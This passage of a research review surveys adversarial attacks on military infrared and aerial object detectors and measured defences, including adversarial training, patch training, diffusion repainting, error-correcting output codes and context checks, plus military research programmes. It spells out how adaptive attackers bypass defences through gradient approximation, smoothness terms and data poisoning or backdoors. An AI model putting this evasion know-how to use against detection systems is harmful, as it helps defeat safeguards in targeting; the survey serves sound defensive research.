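Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that the spread of AI analysis makes data corruption a possible military strategy. They cite the US military's use of the Maven system for targeting in the Iran conflict, and similar decision-support systems in Russia, China and Israel. These examples are evidence that armies increasingly depend on data, which gives their enemies a motive to corrupt it. The examples don't establish the forecast that enemies will make corruption a regular part of warfare. They also concern systems that combine many kinds of information, not infrared detectors in particular.

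INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, calls data poisoning a major strategic vulnerability and includes pretrained models among the possible targets. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* discusses covert American action against adversaries' AI as well as defence against similar attacks. Both sources address what states could or should do, and no confirmed case of a poisoned military detector appears to be public.

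The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has occurred. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* points out that traditional sabotage usually has immediate, visible effects. A backdoor, however, may do nothing until someone shows the detector its trigger. Even then, a crew might mistake a missed vehicle for an ordinary error.

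## Which defences for infrared detectors have been measured?

Adversarial training has the broadest published results for infrared detectors. In 2026 it raised one detector's mean average precision (mAP) under attack from 0.12 to 0.70, but lowered its mAP on clean images from 0.82 to 0.74. It helps less against patches, and one patch still hid people in about two-thirds of test images. Training on random patches and repainting suspicious areas both work better against patches, but their infrared tests provide little evidence of how they perform against an attacker who knows the defence. Other defences work inside the camera, check for poisoned data or add a second camera.

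### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can look strong because the attacker prepared for a different system. Suppose the defender puts a cleaning step D in front of the detector f. An adaptive attacker includes that step in the calculation:

max_δ L(f(D(x + δ)), y)

Here x is the image, y is the correct answer, L is the detector's error, and δ is any change within the attacker's limits. Adversarial training adds no separate step to the finished network, so a white-box attack on that network is already adaptive.

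Some defences only hide the direction in which an attacker should change the image, a problem known as gradient masking. If a defence rounds 256 grey levels to 16, a change of one or two levels usually disappears. Rounding also makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so an attack that relies on the gradient stalls. But a slightly larger change still crosses a rounding boundary, and the network is no better at handling it.

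The usual way around this is to apply D as normal but ignore it when computing the gradient:

∇ₓL(f(D(x)), y) ≈ ∇_zL(f(z), y), at z = D(x)

If the defence is randomised, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Attacks that use only the detector's scores, such as the cold curves by Hu and Shi, need no gradient.

*Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2024) compares defences on ordinary colour photographs. Under an adaptive patch attack, a classifier protected by JPEG compression identified 0.4% of images correctly, and one protected by smoothing identified 1.2%. With DIFFender, the method the paper proposes, the figure was 88.3%.

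*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences for visible-light detectors and found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass them, although defences with complex or random models held up relatively well.

### Adversarial training and its costs

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop:

min_θ E[ max L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with no pixel changed by more than ε

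Training alternates between finding the most damaging change δ and adjusting the weights θ to resist it. If the search for δ takes ten steps, each weight update needs about eleven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one.

Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on clean images. If a distant vehicle is only six grey levels brighter than the field behind it, an attacker who can change each pixel by eight levels can erase it. A network trained to withstand such changes may stop relying on differences that faint, and so miss the vehicle even when nobody is attacking.

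Howard University researchers ran an early test of adversarial training on infrared classifiers in 2020, with some funding from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They trained a small classifier and a larger one, ResNet, on imitation infrared images, which they made by removing the colour from everyday photographs, adjusting the contrast and blurring them. Adversarial training raised ResNet's accuracy under attack from 12% to 69%, and the small network's from 11% to 46%. On real long-wave images of ships, the two networks' accuracy under attack rose by 58 and 40 percentage points.

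Unusually, accuracy on clean images rose too, from 76% to 83% for ResNet. The extra training itself may explain part of this, because the researchers did not include a network given the same amount of extra training on clean images alone. It is also unclear whether they recomputed the attacks against the retrained networks. They ran no physical test, and their grey photographs contain no information about heat.

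### Adding knowledge of heat to the training

*Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) describes KGAT, a method that relies on a regularity in thermal images. The grey levels of cars and people change with the weather, but which of the two is brighter stays the same in most images.

Before training, the software averages the grey levels inside the labelled boxes for each class, does the same for the background, and ranks the results. During training, it repeats the calculation with the boxes that the detector predicts on attacked images. It then compares the two rankings:

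ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dₖ² / (K(K² − 1))

K is the number of items ranked, and dₖ is the difference between item k's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, and reversed ones give −1. With three items, swapping two neighbours gives 0.5.

Ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so ρ has no useful gradient and can't serve directly as a training target. KGAT turns it into a weight for each image instead:

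w_ρ = 1 − ln(1 + βρ), with β = 0.5

An image with the correct order gets a weight of 0.59, and one with the order reversed gets 1.69, almost three times as much.

A further weight favours images whose thermal order is reliable. For each pair of classes, the software takes the share of images in which the first is brighter, subtracts the share in which the second is brighter, and drops any minus sign. A 90–10 split gives 0.8, and an even split gives 0. With S as an image's overall reliability on this scale, the weight is

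w_S = (0.95 + 0.1 · S)^1.1

It varies only from about 0.95 to 1.06. The complete training target is

min_θ (1/N) · Σ w_ρ · w_S · L(f(x + δ; θ), y)

where the sum runs over N images. The physical knowledge therefore decides how much each image counts. The finished detector does not measure temperature, and it runs as fast as before. Each round of training took about 4% longer than with SALC, the earlier form of adversarial training to which the team added KGAT.

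The team tested six detectors, including two designed for infrared (EFLNet and InfMAE). The table shows mAP on M³FD, a collection of 4,200 street images with six classes. The attack took ten steps, could change each pixel by up to 8/255, and alternated between causing errors in class and in position.

| Detector | Clean: ordinary | Clean: SALC | Clean: SALC + KGAT | Attacked: ordinary | Attacked: SALC | Attacked: SALC + KGAT |
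|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.713 | 0.664 | 0.685 | 0.089 | 0.363 | 0.371 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.783 | 0.676 | 0.724 | 0.138 | 0.567 | 0.619 |
| YOLO-v8 | 0.816 | 0.712 | 0.739 | 0.118 | 0.613 | 0.699 |
| DINO | 0.869 | 0.744 | 0.816 | 0.153 | 0.637 | 0.698 |
| EFLNet | 0.881 | 0.802 | 0.826 | 0.064 | 0.636 | 0.661 |
| InfMAE | 0.847 | 0.763 | 0.804 | 0.127 | 0.671 | 0.689 |

Most of the protection comes from adversarial training itself, and KGAT adds 0.8 to 8.6 points. All six detectors in the table score 3 to 8 points lower on clean images with KGAT than after ordinary training, so the abstract's claim that KGAT improves clean accuracy is true only in comparison with SALC.

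InfMAE's average mAP was 0.337 with ordinary training, 0.642 with SALC and 0.669 with KGAT, so KGAT supplied only a small part of the total improvement. The average covers nine scores: one for clean images, five for attacks and three for corrupted images. KGAT also lowered InfMAE's mAP on blurred images from 0.691 to 0.643.

The scores for YOLO-v8 on corrupted images are mixed:

| Corruption | Ordinary | SALC | SALC + KGAT |
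|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.607 |
| Salt noise (white specks) | 0.628 | 0.551 | 0.652 |
| Blur | 0.573 | 0.439 | 0.524 |

KGAT recovered much of the accuracy that SALC had lost on blurred images, but ordinary training still gave higher accuracy on them. This could matter to an army because distant targets often look blurred in thermal images.

When the team repeated the tests on two other datasets, YOLO-v8's mAP under the same attack rose from 0.452 to 0.529 on FLIR's street images and from 0.505 to 0.566 on KAIST, which mainly shows pedestrians. The developers expect smaller gains where there are few classes to rank. They also warn that extreme temperatures can change the order KGAT relies on. Military vehicles might cause a similar problem because their brightness depends on engine heat.

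These tests included an adaptive attacker, since the attacks used the trained networks' own gradients, but the attacks ran for only ten steps, which is a fairly short search. The team also kept the saved version of each network with the best combined score on clean and attacked images. If it used the test images to choose, the results would look better than they should.

KGAT was much less effective against Wei, Yu and Huang's compact insulating patch, which changes pixels by far more than eight grey levels. In a digital test with YOLO-v8, the patch succeeded 65.6% of the time with KGAT and 71.4% with SALC alone. The team did not test KGAT with real patches.

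### Training on patches

A developer can train on patches instead of faint noise. Hu and Shi retrained a YOLOv3 detector on images of people with randomly drawn cold curves. Their optimised curves, AdvIC, then succeeded in 39.6% of simulated cases, down from 94.8%, and the average number of queries rose from 68 to 392. The detector's accuracy on clean images hardly changed (90.7% before, 90.9% after). Judging by the query counts, the attack searched again against the retrained detector, so it was adaptive, but the test was purely digital.

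Hu and colleagues, who studied a fixed pattern of cold patches, measured separately how much an attacker gains by adapting to a defence. Adversarial training cut the original pattern's success rate from 86.2% to 28.2%. A new pattern, optimised against the retrained detector, reached 36.9%, so the attacker regained less than 9 of the 58 percentage points lost. This result is encouraging for defenders, but it comes from simulations with one detector and one search method.

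Strack, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*, avoided optimised patterns altogether. Their method, patch-based occlusion-aware detection (POD), pastes squares of random size, angle and position onto the training images. Some squares are black, some contain random noise, and others invert the grey levels beneath them. The detector also learns to draw boxes around the squares and label them "patch". The classification loss is

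0.9 · L_human + 0.1 · L_patch

so finding people remains the priority.

The table gives average precision for a YOLOv5 detector. The detailed digital patch has too much texture to be made from warm and cold materials. The optimised shape is the same compact insulating patch, tested on a separate set of images.

| Training | No attack | Detailed digital patch | Hot and cold patches | Optimised shape |
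|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Random patches, no patch label | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| POD | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| POD with optimised patches | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

POD had not seen any of these attacks in training. Learning to locate patches helped most against the detailed pattern and made almost no difference against the optimised shape. Training on optimised patches took five times as long and gave no clear benefit.

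Much of a patch's effect seems to come from simply covering the body. A patch of random noise lowered the ordinary detector's score from 0.92 to 0.64, and POD raised it to 0.81. A detector that learns to recognise partly hidden people should also be better at detecting people behind branches and walls.

Strack and colleagues conclude that infrared patch attacks are less effective than researchers had believed. This conclusion is reasonable for the attacks they tested, but their main test set has only 84 images, all showing people at least 120 pixels tall. They simulated the patches digitally, and they report no attack that also tried to suppress the "patch" label. An attacker could also make the label useless as a warning by putting harmless patches on fences and parked cars.

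### Removing the patch before detection

Input defences clean the image before the detector receives it. DIFFender uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. DIFFender adds noise to the image and has the model remove it twice, once with a text prompt and once without. The two results differ most where there is a patch, apparently because patches don't resemble the model's training images. DIFFender averages the difference over several runs, marks the area where it is largest, and uses the model to repaint that area.

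The generator was trained mostly on colour images, so the team gave it ten infrared images as style examples and tuned its prompts on eight attacked ones. Without these and other infrared adjustments, DIFFender made the detector miss 42% of people in unattacked images.

The table shows how often two infrared patches hid people from YOLOv3 after each defence was applied. Wei, Huang and colleagues designed the unified patch for both visible and thermal cameras.

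| Defence | Insulating patch | Unified patch | People lost with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 89.1% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | 83.6% | 62.5% | 1.6% |
| Smoothing | 83.6% | 78.9% | 0.8% |
| Total variation minimisation (stronger smoothing) | 73.4% | 50.0% | 10.2% |
| DIFFender | 14.8% | 10.2% | 7.0% |

DIFFender is clearly the best at stopping the attacks, but the ordinary detections it loses (last column) can outnumber those it restores when few people carry a patch. If one person in 100 carried the insulating patch, DIFFender would on average restore 0.7 of a detection per 100 people and lose about seven ordinary ones. A system could run the detector on both the original and the repainted image and accept a detection from either, but that would probably produce more false alarms.

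DIFFender was also tested physically in infrared. With a real unified patch facing the camera, it cut the attack's success rate from 76.6% to 19.5%. It was less effective at 30 degrees to the side, where it cut the rate from 53.9% to 28.9%. Wei, Kang and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks only on colour photographs, so it is unknown how well the infrared version resists them.

Speed is another obstacle. In the visible-light comparison by Zheng and colleagues, DIFFender took about 12 seconds per image, in which time a camera running at 30 frames per second records about 367 frames. The fastest defence took 44 milliseconds per image. DIFFender's developers suggest running its slower repainting step only when its search step finds a patch.

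Simpler repainting did less well. Hu and Shi gave the defence the exact position of their curves and had it fill them with a grey close to that of the person's body. The attack still succeeded 48.3% of the time, and needed an average of 307 queries. In a similar test by Hu and colleagues, the fixed cold patches still succeeded 66.1% of the time. A real defence would first have to find the patches. Neither team tested repainting on physical patches.

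These results aren't a reliable basis for ranking the repainting methods, because the attacks and images differed. Yong and colleagues describe the evaluation protocols in earlier infrared work as inconsistent and propose a common set of measures.

### Looking for unnatural fine detail

A cheaper check measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

V(x) = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|, over all neighbouring pixels i and j

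The faint full-frame pattern that van Lier and colleagues designed at TNO should raise this total sharply. If a pattern shifts each pixel up or down by eight grey levels at random, neighbouring pixels differ by eight levels on average, even in an empty sky, where they would normally differ by one or two.

Chen and colleagues noted that the edges of physical thermal patches blur, so these patches leave much less of a trace. If a cold patch darkens a torso by 80 brightness levels over eight pixels, neighbouring pixels differ by ten levels at the patch's outline and hardly at all inside it. The edge of the person's body may look much the same.

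Local gradient smoothing, which finds and smooths areas with strong pixel changes, did fairly well in the comparison of visible-light defences. Under attack, it raised the average precision for detecting people from 0.31 to 0.72. But according to Zheng and colleagues, natural-looking patches are hard to stop because they closely resemble ordinary image data, not because of their fine detail.

An adaptive attacker can simply add V to the quantity being minimised:

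min_δ [ s(x + δ) + λ · V(x + δ) ]

where s is the detector's confidence and λ sets the importance of smoothness. Designers of printed patches already use such a term. A smoother pattern may need larger changes to work, which would make it easier for an operator to see.

### Checking the output over time

A system that watches video can compare its detections across frames. One simple rule reports an object when the detector has found it in at least k of the last n frames. If each frame has an independent chance p of a detection, the rule succeeds with probability

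P = Σ_{j=k}^{n} C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n−j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j frames from n. Suppose an attack hides a vehicle in 90% of frames, so p is 0.1. A rule that needs three detections in 30 frames would still reveal the vehicle in any given second with a probability of 59%. A false object that appears in 1% of frames would pass the same test about 0.3% of the time.

Real frames are not independent, because a pattern that works from one angle will probably work in the next frame too. Misses can therefore come in long runs, and the true figure could be far below 59%. The tests of KGAT, POD and DIFFender scored individual images, so they don't show how much such a rule would help.

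A second rule could raise a warning when a tracked vehicle disappears in open ground. It might catch tampering that starts partway through a video, or a heat lamp that someone switches on. It would not catch a person who wears the pattern from the moment they come into view, because the system would never have started tracking them.

Certified defences mathematically guarantee that some patches cannot succeed. According to Zheng and colleagues, the guarantee depends on strict assumptions, and the defender must decide in advance the maximum size and number of patches it covers. Clothing covered with many insulating patches could easily exceed those limits.

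## What have military laboratories studied?

Military laboratories have published attacks on target recognition and defences against such attacks, but they tested most of these on visible-light images. The US Army's Night Vision directorate, which recorded the vehicle imagery used in TNO's infrared attack, appears to have published neither an attack nor a defence. A defence from the Army Research Laboratory kept 57% accuracy under attack in its developers' tests, but other researchers reduced its accuracy to less than 5% with a stronger attack. None of the work described here reports a defence in service.

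The main infrared results from military laboratories come from outside the United States. TNO attacked mid-wave video, the Korean defence agency tested very faint changes, and China's National University of Defense Technology developed an electrically switched panel.

### The Night Vision directorate's record

The directorate's public work on machine learning deals mainly with data and sensors. Besides releasing its vehicle recordings, it asked small companies for software that generates infrared images. The call for proposals on the website of SBIR mentions recent success with "generative adversarial networks", but "adversarial" has a different meaning there. Such a system trains two networks against each other:

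min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The generator G turns random numbers z into an image, and x is a real image. The discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. D learns to tell real images from generated ones, while G learns to make images that D classifies as real. The directorate wanted the generated images as training data, not to mislead a detector.

Its parent organisation, the C5ISR Center, also protects sensors from lasers. According to the U.S. Army's *Army research leading laser defeat innovation backed by institutional knowledge, rapid adaptation*, the Center develops protective materials and components for every waveband that US military systems use, and works with the teams that build these into new platforms. This work is much closer to fielded equipment than the Army's published research on adversarial machine learning. But laser protection only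 keeps the sensor working, and would not prevent a network from making errors on a clear image of a person wearing cold patches.

In 2021, DSIAC answered an inquiry about which kinds of camouflage and deception work against machine learning on the battlefield. The inquirer wanted to develop and field robust target recognition for visible-light and infrared sensors.

The directorate may have studied the problem without publishing, since there are obvious reasons to keep a particular military sensor's weaknesses secret. The public record isn't enough to determine whether it did.

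### An agenda for assured AI

*Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) describes a working group that would share research on adversarial attacks across the US military and intelligence agencies. It sets out an agenda and reports no experiments. Four of its seven authors worked at the C5ISR Center, though the paper doesn't list their directorates. The others came from the Army Research Laboratory, the National Security Agency, and the Army Cyber Institute and the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

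Shipp and colleagues' main criticism is that most defences protect only the trained model. An attacker can also interfere when developers collect data, choose features or install the finished system. The researchers wrote that nobody had sufficiently investigated how to test the security of such systems, or which defence to use against which risk. They also warned that defences developed for images had worked poorly in intrusion-detection software. Similar caution seems sensible when applying defences developed for colour photographs to thermal images.

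One of the attacks they list, the "boiling frog", targets software that keeps learning what is normal. For example, software might flag any reading more than 10 units from a running average, and move that average a tenth of the way towards each new reading. An attacker who always stays just inside the limit can shift the average by about one unit with each reading. After 30 readings, the software accepts values almost 40 units above the original average without ever having raised an alarm. The calibration attack on thermal cameras exploits a similar weakness.

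Shipp and colleagues also wanted researchers to give every attack the same budget and to test many random cases instead of showing single examples, because small changes in training can make a working attack fail and some classes of object are easier to attack than others. TNO's later infrared study probably tested a single pattern at each limit, and its erratic results illustrate the problem.

Yu and Chopra also make the general case for such work in *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a technical note from the Army's Engineer Research and Development Center. They expect automated analysis of sensor data to become a larger part of military decisions.

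### Shared tests and programmes

Shipp and colleagues cite several research programmes as successes, but they offer the programmes' existence as evidence rather than measured results. One of these is Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. GARD aimed to develop theories, algorithms and testbeds for models that can withstand a range of attacks, according to Route Fifty's *Thwarting adversarial AI with context awareness*.

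A testbed lets different teams run the same attacks on the same images and measure success in the same way. The infrared literature needs one because some patches did far worse in competitors' tests than in their designers' own, and without a common test it is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from the patch rather than the test. But a testbed can mislead if developers tune their defences to the attacks it contains.

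Before GARD began, Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018) wrote a report for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, proposing a framework for evaluating and building robustness. One danger they considered was an enemy poisoning the training data of a target recognition system.

IARPA (the US intelligence agencies' research arm) and the Army Research Office addressed that danger in a separate programme, TrojAI. They sought proposals for software that could automatically inspect a trained model and predict whether it contained a backdoor. TNO's AutoDetect addresses the same problem by checking the images before training.

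Researchers have also studied adversarial machine learning in radar. Slides from IEEE AESS, an engineering society for aerospace and electronic systems, list work on adversarial training and noise resistance for recognizing targets in radar images. Radar measures reflections of its own signal rather than heat, so those results provide little evidence about thermal imaging.

DARPA has since turned to testing complete systems through its SABER programme. DARPA (2025) said it started the programme because operational "red-teaming" of AI, meaning trial attacks under realistic conditions, did not exist.

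### Searching for weaknesses with simulated infrared images

In 2023, researchers addressing what they described as an Army problem built a simulator that generates physically accurate infrared images and used it to look for weaknesses in the detector YOLOv5. They used simulated images because the search required targets in many poses, lighting conditions and environments, and real infrared images with that much variety are expensive to collect and label.

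The general method resembles the design of a patch, but the software varies the scene instead of a pattern:

θ* = arg min_θ s(R(θ))

θ describes the conditions, such as the vehicle's direction, the time of day and the temperature of the engine. R(θ) is the simulated image, and s is the detector's confidence that the vehicle is there. The aim is to find ordinary conditions in which the detector fails. If a simulator produced ten images a second, it could cover 864,000 combinations of conditions in a day, far more than anyone could film with a real vehicle.

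However, the search may find flaws in the simulator rather than the detector. If the simulated exhaust is too cool or the ground too smooth, the detector may fail on images that no camera would record. A developer would need to film at least the worst cases with a real vehicle before relying on them.

The 2023 work concluded that the approach could reveal important weaknesses, with implications for protecting vehicles from target recognition and for training better recognition software. This finding about a method does not establish how often a fielded system would fail. The study by the Alan Turing Institute and the Army Research Laboratory went further by using synthetic images to reduce the weakness it found, the detector's reliance on hot spots.

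### Output codes that tolerate errors

The Army Research Laboratory's best-documented defence changes the form of a network's output. Ananthram Swami, one of the defence's two inventors, has argued that confidence in machine learning is crucial if the Army is to use it on the battlefield, according to AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association.

A standard classifier has one output for each class. The software converts these raw scores z into probabilities with the softmax function:

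p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

In a two-class network, the softmax converts scores of 6 for "truck" and 2 for "car" into a 98% probability of "truck". If an attacker raises only the "car" score, from 2 to 10, the probability of "car" becomes 98%. The softmax gives the classes similar probabilities only when their scores are nearly equal, so the network's answer tends to have a high probability even when an attack has made it wrong.

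In 2019, Verma and Swami adapted a method from telecommunications in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*. Engineers who send messages over a noisy line use codewords that differ in many places, so that a few errors don't turn one codeword into another. Verma and Swami gave each class a codeword of 16, 32 or 64 values, each either +1 or −1. Each output of the network then distinguishes between two groups of classes, such as a group containing aircraft, cats and ships and a group containing everything else, and the grouping differs from output to output.

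To read the answer, the software compares the outputs with every codeword:

p(k) = max(t · C_k, 0) / Σᵢ max(t · Cᵢ, 0)

C_k is the codeword for class k, and t is the list of outputs after the tanh function maps each one to a value between −1 and 1. The product t · C_k is high when the outputs match the codeword.

With 16 values, any two codewords differ in eight places, compared with only two in the standard arrangement. An output that perfectly matches the correct class's codeword scores 16 for that class and 0 for every other. If an attacker reverses the three outputs that most favour one wrong class, the correct class still leads by 10 to 6. Four such reversals produce a tie at 8, and the attacker needs five to win.

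This works only if the outputs don't all fail together. Verma and Swami therefore divided the outputs among several separate networks, so that an altered image that misleads one might not mislead the others.

They tested the method on handwritten digits and on CIFAR10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR10, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031 of the brightness range, about eight grey levels, the same limit TNO later chose. The table gives accuracy in their own tests.

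| Classifier | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.4% | 7.0% |
| 16-value code | 88.8% | 51.5% |
| 32-value code | 89.1% | 57.4% |
| 64-value code | 89.6% | 60.1% |
| Adversarial training | 87.1% | 47.0% |

The codes apparently gave better protection than adversarial training, without loss of accuracy on clean images. They also required less computation, because the developer doesn't have to attack the network during training, and the network with the 32-value code was about a seventeenth the size of the adversarially trained one.

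In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially weakened 13 published defences, including Verma and Swami's. Verma and Swami had considered whether their defence only hid the gradient from the attacker. They thought it did not, because accuracy fell towards zero as the permitted change grew, as it should when an attack is working, but this check was not enough. Nearly all of the developers of the 13 defences had already tried attacks adapted to their own defence.

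Philippon and Gagné (2023) explain in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* why the 57.4% fell below 5% with the same limit on the changes. The stronger attack worked on the raw outputs, bypassing the steps that had been masking the gradient. One of those steps is the tanh function, whose slope is 1 when a raw output is 0 but only about 0.0002 when the output is 5. At that point, an attacker who calculates through the function sees almost no effect from changing a pixel.

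Philippon and Gagné also rebuilt Verma and Swami's method, in which several outputs shared a network, to see whether any real protection remained. They varied the number of outputs that shared layers and ran a series of adaptive attacks on CIFAR10. The table gives the accuracy of 16-value codes under the most damaging attack within the pixel limit.

| Outputs that share layers | No attack | Most damaging attack |
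|---|---|---|
| Groups of four | 88.5% | 1.4% |
| Groups of two | 87.5% | 7.1% |
| None | 85.8% | 26.4% |

The accuracy of ordinary networks, and of groups of them that voted on the answer, fell to about zero. The code therefore provides some protection when every output has its own network, but the remaining accuracy is only about half of the 51.5% that Verma and Swami reported for 16-value codes. Longer codes did not help, as accuracy under the most damaging attack was 25.0% with 32 values and separate networks. Philippon and Gagné improved the protection by combining the codes with adversarial training, but this gives up the original advantage of needing little computation to train.

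The method is also poorly suited to stopping the attack that matters most to a soldier, which hides a vehicle from detection. A code groups many classes differently for each output, so each output learns a different task. When the task is only to decide whether an object is present, every output has to learn the same split between "object" and "nothing". Separate networks could still vote on the answer, but the code would not make them differ. No infrared test of the method appears to have been published, and the Army Research Laboratory's result comes from small colour pictures.

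### Using the rest of the scene

*Connecting the Dots* (2020) presents a defence that checks whether a detected object fits its surroundings. For example, a speed-limit sign rarely stands beside a pedestrian crossing, so if a detector reports one there, somebody may have altered a stop sign. Li, Zhu and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, developed the defence with Swami and a second co-author from the Army Research Laboratory.

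The defence works with Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies each region. It links every region to all the others and to the scene as a whole. It learns four kinds of relationship: between regions that cover the same object, between different objects, between an object and its background, and between an object and the entire scene.

For each region, the software builds a "context profile", a list of numbers that describes how the region looks and how much information from the rest of the scene changed that description. An autoencoder, the kind of network that AutoDetect uses, then learns the usual profiles for one class. There is one autoencoder per class and another for plain background. If the detector assigns class c to a region with profile x, the system raises an alarm when

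d(x, A_c(x)) > τ

where A_c is the autoencoder for that class, d measures the difference between the profile and its reconstruction, and τ is a threshold. The profile of a stop sign should fit badly into an autoencoder that has only ever learned from speed-limit signs. The autoencoders train on clean images, so the developer doesn't need examples of attacks.

Li and colleagues tested the system on two collections of everyday photographs, against attacks that changed an object's class, hid an object or created a false one. In most cases, the system rated a random attacked region as more suspicious than a random clean one over 95% of the time. This was 20% to 35% better than an earlier method that simplifies the image and checks whether the output changes.

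That score doesn't measure how many false alarms a user would face. If the check wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary regions and each frame contained 50 of them, a camera running at 30 frames a second would produce 15 false alarms every second. Software could combine alarms over time, but the threshold would still have to be strict enough to flag far fewer than 1% of ordinary regions.

The paper became the basis for a one-year DARPA project with a grant of nearly $1 million, according to Route Fifty. The project was part of DARPA's Machine Vision Disruption programme and aimed at more than a defence. The group's leader, Amit Roy-Chowdhury, described work on attacks that also take context into account.

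In the original tests, the attacker changed only one object or one patch of background. A year later, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) at the same university reported in *ADC* that an attacker who plans for the context check can usually evade it and still fool the detector. They called robust checking an open problem.

Military scenes would also be harder for a context check than streets. Regulations determine where traffic signs stand, but a crew may park a tank in a barn or a supermarket car park because nobody expects it there. The check could then treat a correct detection as suspicious. The Army's public infrared recordings show a single vehicle on open ground, so they contain few relationships to learn from. An empty field is also plausible, so the scene would offer little evidence that a vehicle had vanished from it. The defence would have to rely on the region's appearance, and a small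 thermal target offers little detail.

### Patches that hide aircraft from above

TNO's work on the subject began with visible light. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander et al., 2020), a study with the Dutch defence ministry, tested whether a printed patch could hide a parked aircraft from software that searches aerial images. The researchers argued that people can't inspect everything a drone records, so if the software doesn't mark an aircraft, an operator may never see the image. A patch could therefore be enough to keep operators from noticing an aircraft that is in plain view and difficult to cover with a net.

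The team optimised patches against the YOLOv2 detector and pasted them onto aircraft in satellite and Google Earth images. As a control, it pasted random-noise patches of the same size in the same places. The table shows the detector's average precision for two of the five arrangements it tried.

| Patch | Random noise | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Smaller | 94.0% | 37.8% |

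The larger patch had a greater total effect, but about half of it came from simply covering part of the aircraft. About nine-tenths of the smaller patch's effect came from its pattern. Three other arrangements, including less colourful patches and patches beside the aircraft, were no more effective than the smaller patch, and some were much less effective.

Adhikari and colleagues scored the detector against its own detections in the original images, treating the aircraft it found with a confidence of at least 0.4 as the correct answers. Its score without a patch was therefore 100%, and aircraft it missed in those images didn't count.

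Lowering the confidence threshold would probably not have recovered many of the hidden aircraft. In one example image, the detector's confidence stayed between 0.45 and 0.78 for most jets with random patches, but fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 for most jets with optimised patches. Some of the thermal patches, by contrast, lowered a person's score to only just below a high threshold.

The study was entirely digital and tested only YOLOv2. The team expected a printed patch to have a similar effect, because it had varied the patch's angle, contrast and noise during optimisation, but it had not yet put one on a real aircraft. None of these figures applies to a thermal camera. TNO's attack on infrared video four years later altered the camera's output instead of the target.

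In 2020, Adhikari and colleagues were also developing a tool that would flag possible attacks for an operator, who would judge them and send corrections back to improve the detector. They reported no test of the tool.

### Camouflage for warships

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) studied whether paint could make software mistake a frigate for a civilian ship, since a navy can't eliminate a ship's visible and infrared signatures, and flares or smoke hide it only briefly. The idea has a precedent in the dazzle camouflage of the World Wars, whose bold shapes made a ship's speed, distance and heading harder to judge.

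After showing that such a pattern could fool one known classifier, the group turned to unknown ones. In *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020) trained seven classifiers on greyscale photographs in visible light. Four were trained only on images of frigates and cruise ships, and the other three on 93,000 images of many military and civilian ship types. A generator network then produced patterns for part of a frigate's side. The team called this a generative adversarial network, but it kept the classifiers fixed while training the generator.

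A pattern made to fool one of the frigate-and-cruise-ship classifiers succeeded on five of six test images, but it never fooled any of the three classifiers with the broader training. A second pattern, made to fool one of those three, easily fooled its target but had mixed effects on the other classifiers. The team found some of these results hard to explain and called for more tests.

A third pattern was designed only to lower the confidence of four classifiers. Each classifier then labelled at least two of the six frigates as civilian, but still labelled at least one as military. The generator had trained against all four, so the test doesn't show that the pattern would work on a classifier not used in training.

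Six images are too few for firm conclusions in either direction. If a pattern worked on 39% of ships, it would still fail on all six about one time in twenty. The six photographs also illustrate the generators' training set, so the patterns may have been tested on images used to create them.

The controls were more convincing. Before the main tests, the team covered the same part of each frigate with a checkerboard or pieces of cruise ships, and every classifier still identified a warship with high confidence. The optimised patterns therefore did more than hide useful detail.

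The patterns existed only in software, and FFI did not report painting them on a ship. An earlier study by the group suggests that extending the work to infrared would be difficult. It found that the patterns withstood noise and clutter better than a loss of contrast or resolution, and distant ships often appear in thermal images with low contrast and resolution.

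## Would these attacks work on a battlefield, and who is testing that?

Nobody has publicly shown that these attacks work under realistic military conditions. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), from the American research organisation RAND, found that printed patches on a Jeep stopped confusing detectors once the drone filming it rose above about 30 metres. But the trial did not use a thermal camera, and later attacks have overcome one of the obstacles that RAND expected to stop them. In 2025, DARPA began its SABER programme to test complete systems. At least three companies have won SABER contracts, worth about $12.6 million in total, but no results appear to be public.

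### What has to go right for the attacker

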